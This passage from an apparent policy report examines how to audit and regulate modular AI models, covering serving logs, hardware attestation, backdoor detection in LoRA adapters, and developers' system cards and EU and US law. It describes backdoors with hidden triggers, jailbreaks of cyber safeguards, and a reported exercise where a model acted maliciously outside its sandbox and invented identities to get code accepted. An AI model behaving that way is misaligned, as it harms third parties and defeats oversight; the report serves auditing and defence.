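The provider can give the latest code to an outside party every day. If it later changes, removes or inserts an earlier entry, the codes will no longer match. The entries can contain hashes of the requests, so the auditor doesn't have to read a laboratory's questions. But a provider can still write a false entry in the first place, or leave out a request. Customers can help detect omissions if each answer comes with a receipt that the auditor can look up in the log.

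### Attestation

Attestation addresses false entries by having hardware produce part of the record. A secure processor hashes the software and data it loads and signs the hashes with a key protected inside the chip. The auditor sends a random number for the processor to include in the signed report, so the provider can't reuse an old report. The auditor then checks the signature using the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the manifest. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors with this feature.

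An attestation report made when the machine starts covers the serving software and perhaps the core, but it can't identify a module attached an hour later. The approved software therefore has to hash each module before attaching it and sign a receipt for each request that records the switch settings. The auditor also has to inspect that software, because attestation proves which program ran but not that it handles switches, caches and permits correctly.

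The size of commercial services makes this harder. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and divides its models across tens of chips or more. An auditor would need compatible evidence from every chip used for an answer and every kind of hardware in use. A provider could limit the work by serving the dangerous modules only from a small group of attested machines. That would give good evidence about the laboratory's requests but wouldn't rule out a copy of the module on an unattested machine elsewhere.

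Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker and the security of the chip's design. If an attacker extracts the signing key or breaks the chip's isolation, outsiders can no longer rely on the reports.

### Testing the service from outside

An outsider with no access to a service's servers can run the approved configuration on a trusted machine, send the same prompts to it and to the service, and test whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. Prompts about the module's subject are the most informative, because the configurations differ most there.

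Suppose the core answers 50% of a set of harmless virology questions correctly and the virology configuration answers 70%. If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction, the number of questions needed to tell them apart is about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2,$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two accuracies. With 0.5 and 0.7, this gives 62 questions. A modest test can therefore reveal that a provider is serving the wrong configuration to everyone.

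Occasional errors are much harder to detect from accuracy alone. If only 0.8% of public requests reach a server with the module, average accuracy rises from 50% to 50.16%, and by the same formula the auditor would need more than a million questions to detect the change. With a reliable receipt for each answer, the auditor would need only about 375 requests for a 95% chance of catching at least one error. Because requests from the same conversation or account may keep going to the same server, the auditor should use separate conversations and preferably separate accounts. Receipts and statistical tests work best together, since the tests can expose a provider whose receipts are consistently false.

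An outsider can't tell from a difference in answers alone whether the provider attached another module, changed the system prompt or stored the weights at lower precision. Compiler faults can also change answers, and one that Anthropic described appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and whether debugging tools were on. Matching answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a server could have the virology module attached but refuse requests that need it, and from outside it would look like a core without the module. A dishonest provider might also recognise the auditor's prompts and handle them differently, so the test has to resemble ordinary traffic.

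### Comparing a module on and off

An auditor with the weights can examine a module directly by running the same prompts with it on and off. For each prompt $x$, the difference in the model's predictions for the next token $y$ is

$$D(x) = \sum_y p_{\text{on}}(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{on}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{off}}(y \mid x)}.$$

$D$ is 0 when the module changes nothing. For a virology module, it should be large on virology text and small elsewhere. The auditor can rank thousands of varied prompts by $D$ and read the unexpected ones near the top, such as a question about bank accounts or a request the model should refuse. With GRAM, the auditor can also easily measure the vector the module adds in each layer, which can reveal an effect inside the model before it reaches the answer.

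The comparison covers only what the module adds to the core, so the auditor needs elicitation tests to find out what knowledge the core itself contains. It also covers only the prompts in the test. A module may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could compare millions of ordinary answers without finding the backdoor. This matters most for adapters from outside suppliers, whose training data the operator can't inspect.

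### Screening the weights

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for backdoors without running the model. A standard calculation breaks the change that a LoRA adapter makes to a matrix into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The researchers expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in a few directions, because it usually links a simple trigger to a simple response. They measured the concentration in several ways, including

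$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j, \qquad \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. Four equal singular values give $E = 0.25$ and $H = 1.39$. If one of the four has 97% of the total and the others 1% each, $E$ rises to 0.97 and $H$ falls to 0.17.

The other three statistics are the largest singular value itself, the overall size of the change, and a measure of how many extreme values the change contains. Calculating all five for each of the four matrices in an attention block gives 20 numbers per adapter. For each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 2 to 3 billion parameters), the researchers fitted a simple classifier to 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each classifier correctly classified all of the 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters it was tested on.

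A detector that catches all 50 backdoored adapters in a test could still have a true miss rate of up to 5.8%, by the same calculation used earlier for clean safety tests. Its false-alarm rate could also be as high as 5.8%. In a large collection where one adapter in a thousand has a backdoor, that rate would produce 58 false alarms for each backdoored adapter.

The test adapters were also much alike, since they changed a single layer, used one of two kinds of trigger, and came from the same process as the adapters used to fit the classifier. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, and left open whether it would catch an attacker who does. The most informative statistic differed between the three families, so every new family needs its own labelled collection.

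That requirement is a serious obstacle for GRAM, because a developer who trains one core with four modules doesn't have several hundred comparable modules to define what is normal. The modules are also small MLPs, not low-rank changes to attention matrices, so the pattern found in LoRA adapters may not appear in them. A clean result would mean only that the module has no backdoor of a familiar kind, and would not reveal which subjects the module contains.

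### Comparing refusal directions

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, use the model's activity instead, and they try to suppress a backdoor as well as reveal it. At each layer $l$, they subtract the model's average activity on harmless prompts from its average activity on harmful ones. This gives the refusal direction, $r_l$, so called because earlier research linked it to whether a model refuses. They calculate it for a trusted base model with and without the adapter, then measure the angle between the two directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, an adapter trained on clean data turned the direction moderately, while five backdoored adapters turned it much further. They didn't need to know the trigger. But they compared the backdoored adapters with only one clean adapter, which is too few to establish how often harmless adapters would look suspicious.

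The defence weakens the backdoor by adding a fixed vector to the activations in the last eight layers while the model runs. Most of this vector points along the base model's refusal direction, and a smaller part adjusts for the adapter. The backdoors in the experiment made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The table shows their average success rate across the five attacks, before and after the defence, for adapters trained on two ordinary tasks.

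| Model | Mathematics adapters | Common-sense adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77% → 39% | 74% → 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 40% | 75% → 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 78% → 50% | 79% → 71% |

Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by only about 1 to 2 points on average, and preparing the defence took less than 20 seconds. But the attack still worked 39% to 71% of the time, so the defended model is far from safe. When the adapter's maker had planned for the defence during training, it cut the attack's success rate by only about 22% in relative terms, instead of 56%. Applying the vector to all layers instead of the last eight reduced accuracy on mathematics to zero, so an operator can't simply strengthen the defence by applying it more widely.

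Huo and colleagues assume that the operator has a trusted base model. This assumption suits an outside adapter attached to a well-tested core. It suits GRAM less well, because the core and modules train together and a fault in the training data could affect both. The developer may also have trained the laboratory's configuration to answer virology questions that the public version refuses, and that legitimate change could turn the refusal direction too. An auditor might then mistake a working virology module for a backdoored one, and the defence could restore the refusals that the laboratory had permission to avoid.

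## What do developers' reports and the law say about configurations?

No developer is known to sell a model with removable modules for dangerous subjects, so regulators have not yet had to rule on one. The closest current practice is to serve one set of weights under different safeguards. Reports on models served this way show how their developers choose which version to test, and existing laws give some idea of how a regulator might treat a module.

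### One set of weights, two products

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of vetted partners. Both use the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers for sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

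A system card is a developer's report on its tests before a release. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version tested depends on the claim:

| Claim | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Skill at cyberattacks | Mythos 5 with safeguards off |
| Strength of the cyber safeguards | Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards |
| Help with known biological weapons | An earlier "helpful-only" version, with harmlessness safeguards removed |
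| Help with novel biological weapons | Final Mythos 5 for automated tests, the helpful-only version for expert red teaming |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) | Mythos 5 alone, plus a smaller set of tests on Fable 5 |

Some claims about Fable 5 are therefore inferences. Anthropic publishes no results for Fable 5's skill at cyberattacks. It reasons that the classifiers trigger consistently on these tests and hand the work to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 must perform about as well as Opus 4.8. This inference matters a lot because Mythos 5 produced a working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

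On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Fable 5, the stronger model, may have done useful work by then, and if Opus 4.8 continues from there, the pair could do better than Opus 4.8 alone. The handover probably still sets an attacker back a great deal, because Opus 4.8 often got partway through the Firefox test but rarely finished it. Anthropic reports no cyber score for a run that switches models partway.

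In its launch announcement, Anthropic argues that Fable 5's alignment will be similar to that of Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. The main audit consisted of about 2,900 investigations of Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards. A smaller audit consisted of about 440 investigations of Fable 5 with the safeguards, and covered only attempts at misuse. Fable 5 seemed less open to misuse than Opus 4.8, but more than half of the conversations included a switch to Opus 4.8, so the result reflects both models' behavior.

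Some of the evidence on safeguards also comes from a different model. Anthropic's public competition for finding jailbreaks, which had received about 100,000 attempts by June 5, used Opus 4.8. The text classifier was the same as Fable 5's, but the probe was trained on Opus 4.8's internal activity. Shire and Kim found that a probe's false alarms and misses can change a lot between models, so the competition is better evidence about the classifier than about Fable 5's probe. Participants in a private competition attacked Fable 5 itself.

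The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the capabilities of early versions of Mythos 5 and the robustness of the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers developed a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a whole task.

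Keeping track of versions is difficult even with only two products. Two days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections of the system card that had labeled Fable 5 as Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next release, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, contradicts itself twice. One passage says that all the catastrophic-risk evaluations used the final Mythos 5.1, but another says that several biology scores came from an earlier helpful-only version. The card also describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards in one place and no safeguards in another. These contradictions probably arose because "Mythos 5.1" refers to both a product and a test version.

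Mythos 5.1 may itself have several configurations. Anthropic relaxes the life-science safeguards through one verification program and plans to relax the cyber safeguards through another. If a customer can qualify for either program alone, three versions will be in use, just as two modules would give three configurations besides the core.

### Which version of Astra?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model OpenAI places at the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI ran its main refusal and jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers it uses in production. It notes that the jailbreak results measure only one layer of protection.

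For cybersecurity work, OpenAI also reports results at two levels of access. One is ordinary access, and the other is Daybreak Blue, a program for people who defend computer systems. The figures are the percentages of tasks that Astra completed:

| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red teaming (simulated attacks) | 7.4% | 76.9% |

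A single score for Astra would be badly wrong for one of these groups. A developer of a modular model could use the same format, with one column for each configuration. OpenAI's two columns don't cover everything that varies. For example, accounts flagged as high-risk get a stricter refusal setting, and the monitor for unauthorized actions doesn't run on one of OpenAI's programming interfaces.

Refusals can also determine whether a model scores above or below a warning level on a capability test. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score was 90%. The true score is probably in between, since Astra would not have answered all of those questions correctly.

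UK AISI tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. According to OpenAI's card, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some runs it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to get the code accepted. Other AI models simulated all the tools, so no real project was affected. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500.

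UK AISI reported in a September 28 post that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. The 12% figure comes from simulations and is not an estimate for customers, whose version runs with classifiers and usually a monitor. The drop from 60 to 2 shows that the wording of the instructions can matter as much as the model version.

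A model version that exists only for testing can still do harm. OpenAI reports that in an earlier exercise, UK AISI disabled the cyber classifiers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and gave agents live internet access. Of the 19 events the institute identified, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. SecurityBrief UK reported that the institute worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove material an agent had left there. The institute stressed that customers could not buy the configurations it had tested. That is relevant to customers' risk, but a rule limited to products on sale would not have covered this exercise.

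### Why a safeguard differs from a module

A classifier outside the model can pass on the model's answer, block it or send the request to another model. It can't give the main model new knowledge. Testing Mythos 5 without classifiers therefore gives a reasonable upper limit on Fable 5's capabilities, as long as the developer also tests the fallback model. The main gap in these tests is that they don't cover tasks that start with one model and end with the other.

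A helpful-only version gives a less certain limit because different training has given it different weights. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test of predicting which animal cells certain coronaviruses can enter, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45. OpenAI reported the higher score for the protein test, which is a sensible precaution. Anthropic did not directly compare its helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

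Detaching a module changes the calculation inside the model, so it can raise or lower a score. The assumption that the full system is at least as capable as every smaller configuration failed when Roland and colleagues tested combined LoRA adapters. "Tested with all safeguards off" is therefore a much stronger statement than "tested with all modules attached".

Anthropic's argument about alignment doesn't apply here either, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share all their weights, while the public core and the vaccine laboratory's configuration share only the core. A developer who claimed that these two would behave similarly because they were "the same model" would need test results to support the claim.

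### When does a change create a new model in the EU?

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems, which combine a model with other parts such as a user interface. The strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". This wording doesn't specify which modules should be attached during the test.

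GRAM is far below the threshold so far. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token. For Roland and colleagues' largest model, with 5 billion weights and 99 billion general tokens, that gives about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, less than 1/3,000 of the threshold.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as the same model if its original provider develops it further after the main training run. A developer who added a virology module would therefore keep its existing duties. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant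 legal threshold instead, which is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for a model with systemic risk.

An adapter would hardly ever reach a third. Suppose the original model has $N$ weights and trained on $D$ tokens, so its training took about $6ND$ operations. Of the six operations per weight, two run the model, two carry the error signal back through the layers and two calculate how each weight should change. Training a LoRA adapter on $d$ tokens skips nearly all of the last two, because the core is frozen. It therefore takes about $4Nd$ operations, and the ratio is

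$$\frac{4Nd}{6ND} = \frac{2d}{3D}.$$

Training an adapter takes more than a third of the original training compute only if the adapter trains on more than half as many tokens as the original model did. In Roland and colleagues' experiment on dual-use text, the general data had 16 billion tokens and the virology data about 40 million. One pass through the virology data would take about 0.17% of the original training compute. To reach a third, the adapter would have to train on the virology data 200 times.

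With GRAM, the modules already exist when the main training run ends, so attaching one uses no training compute. Under the compute test, attaching a module would therefore never create a new model, even if the module supplied the model's most dangerous ability. Compute is easy to measure and may be a fair guide to the effects of general fine-tuning, but it is a poor guide to those of a small module that covers a hazardous subject. The Commission calls its test indicative, so it could rely on the change in capability or risk instead, but a developer can't be sure in advance that it would.

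The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to addressing configurations. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a company gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, which must describe the versions the company makes available or uses, including differences in their risks and safeguards. A GRAM configuration fits naturally under "version", though the code wasn't written with modules in mind. Under the same chapter, testers should also bring out a model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and under conditions that match its expected use. For a modular model, that would mean testing the configurations that people will run.

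Under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, a change is instead a "substantial modification" if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. A provider could therefore list every configuration in the first assessment and switch among them later without a new assessment. This would work well for modules, provided the assessor examined the listed configurations.

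### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Deploying a model broadly means making it available to a third party.

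SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in a published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough for a new report. One developer could decide that all sixteen configurations of a four-module model are one model, because training produced them together. Another could treat the virology configuration as a modified version, because it can do things that the public core can't. Both readings seem defensible under the law's wording, so whether the virology configuration needs a new report would depend largely on the developer's own criteria.

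The developer can also put the required information in a larger document such as a system card. One card for all configurations would probably be enough, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic has a single compliance framework for SB 53 and the EU code. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule could matter if a developer claimed that its public core was safe based only on a test of the full system.

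New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, so the same uncertainty about modified versions is likely to arise under it.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An annual audit suits a model that rarely changes better than one whose parts can change separately. If a developer replaced its virology module every month, customers could use eleven more versions between audits. The auditor would have to check the developer's procedure for testing and approving modules, as well as the configurations in use on the day of the visit. The auditor would also need attestation or reliable logs to confirm which configurations had run during the year.

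### Reporting the difference

Voluntary standards for reporting tests are more specific about versions than these laws. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed one for chemical and biological evaluations. Developers would identify the version they tested, explain how it relates to the released version, and state which safeguards were active, so that readers can judge how far a result applies to the product. NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, AI 800-1, is also voluntary.

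A developer could follow STREAM and still not report which modules were attached during testing, which is the most important fact about a modular model. "Final version, safeguards off" is enough to identify Mythos 5, but with GRAM the same description could fit sixteen configurations. A complete entry would also list the attached modules, their versions and their strengths. If the tested configuration was not the one released, the report should explain why the result still applies. Anthropic does this for its helpful-only version, stating that it expects similar capabilities but has made no direct comparison, so readers can judge that expectation for themselves.

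### The evaluated configuration in computer security

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. The maker writes a security target, a document that defines the product under evaluation and states its security claims. An independent laboratory tests those claims, and a national body issues the certificate. US certificates apply only to a specific version of the product "in its evaluated configuration".

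An operating system has too many settings for a laboratory to test every combination, but the standard requires every configuration covered by the certificate to meet the security requirements. The usual solution is to restrict the settings. The product's instructions specify which options to switch on or off, and a buyer who doesn't follow them is no longer using the certified configuration.

A rule allowing at most one module to be attached at a time would reduce a modular model's sixteen configurations to five, and a certificate could name those five. But a buyer of a Common Criteria-certified product can check the settings on their own machine, whereas a user of an AI service has to trust that the provider's server is running a certified configuration.

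Certificates can also cover a configuration that few people use. In 1995, under an older US scheme, Microsoft obtained a security rating for Windows NT 3.5 running on a computer with no network connection. The rating was accurate but of little use to an office with networked computers. A safety result for a full system that no customer is allowed to run would have the same weakness.

Common Criteria also has a procedure for updates, in which the maker analyzes how a change affects security. If the effect is minor, the certifying body can extend the certificate without a full evaluation, but if it is major, the laboratory evaluates the product again. Regulators could use a similar procedure for a new module, but engineers understand ordinary software much better than the interactions between modules. Until there is evidence on which changes are harmless, a regulator would have good reason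 to treat any new module as a major change for the configurations that include it.

### Which object should a regulator choose?

The best argument for regulating the full system is that a thief or an insider can attach any module, whatever rule the developer applies to users. Security rules should therefore cover the core and all its modules together. Covering them together also stops a developer from avoiding a rule by dividing a dangerous ability among several modules. For example, one module might help design a virus and another help plan the laboratory work. Each configuration could stay below the regulator's limit, but two cooperating agents could still combine the modules' abilities.

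Regulating only the full system has two drawbacks. The public core would face the same restrictions as the virology configuration, even if elicitation tests showed that it lacked the dangerous knowledge, so developers would have less reason to separate the capabilities. A single test of the full system would also miss problems in the configurations that people use, because refusals and capabilities may differ between configurations.

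Regulating each configuration solves both problems, because the core could face lighter rules and users would get a version that someone had tested. The drawback is the amount of testing. If a model has ten modules and only one can be attached at a time, a major release would need eleven full evaluations, which a large developer might manage but a small one might not. The regulator would also need a way to verify which configuration ran.

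The better choice is to set the scope of each duty separately. Security and incident reporting should cover the complete set of weights, including versions used only for testing. Claims about how a product behaves should cover each configuration that users can access. A limit on dangerous capability should apply to the most capable configuration that anyone can access. The developer has to find that configuration by testing, because it may not be the full system. The developer would submit a list of permitted configurations, and the server would block any other. Testing the listed configurations would cost more than testing the full system once, but the developer could control the cost by keeping the list short.

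This scheme is harder to apply to adapters that customers make. If a hospital trains its own adapter for a developer's core, the developer will not have tested the combination, and the hospital may not have the staff to test it. Under the EU's compute test, the hospital would almost certainly not become the provider of a new model. The developer could test each customer's adapter before allowing it to run, but this would be slow and might require access to confidential data. A less burdensome rule would require new tests only for adapters trained on listed hazardous subjects. But training on unlisted subjects can also cause emergent misalignment, so the rule would also have to require a short behavior test for every adapter.
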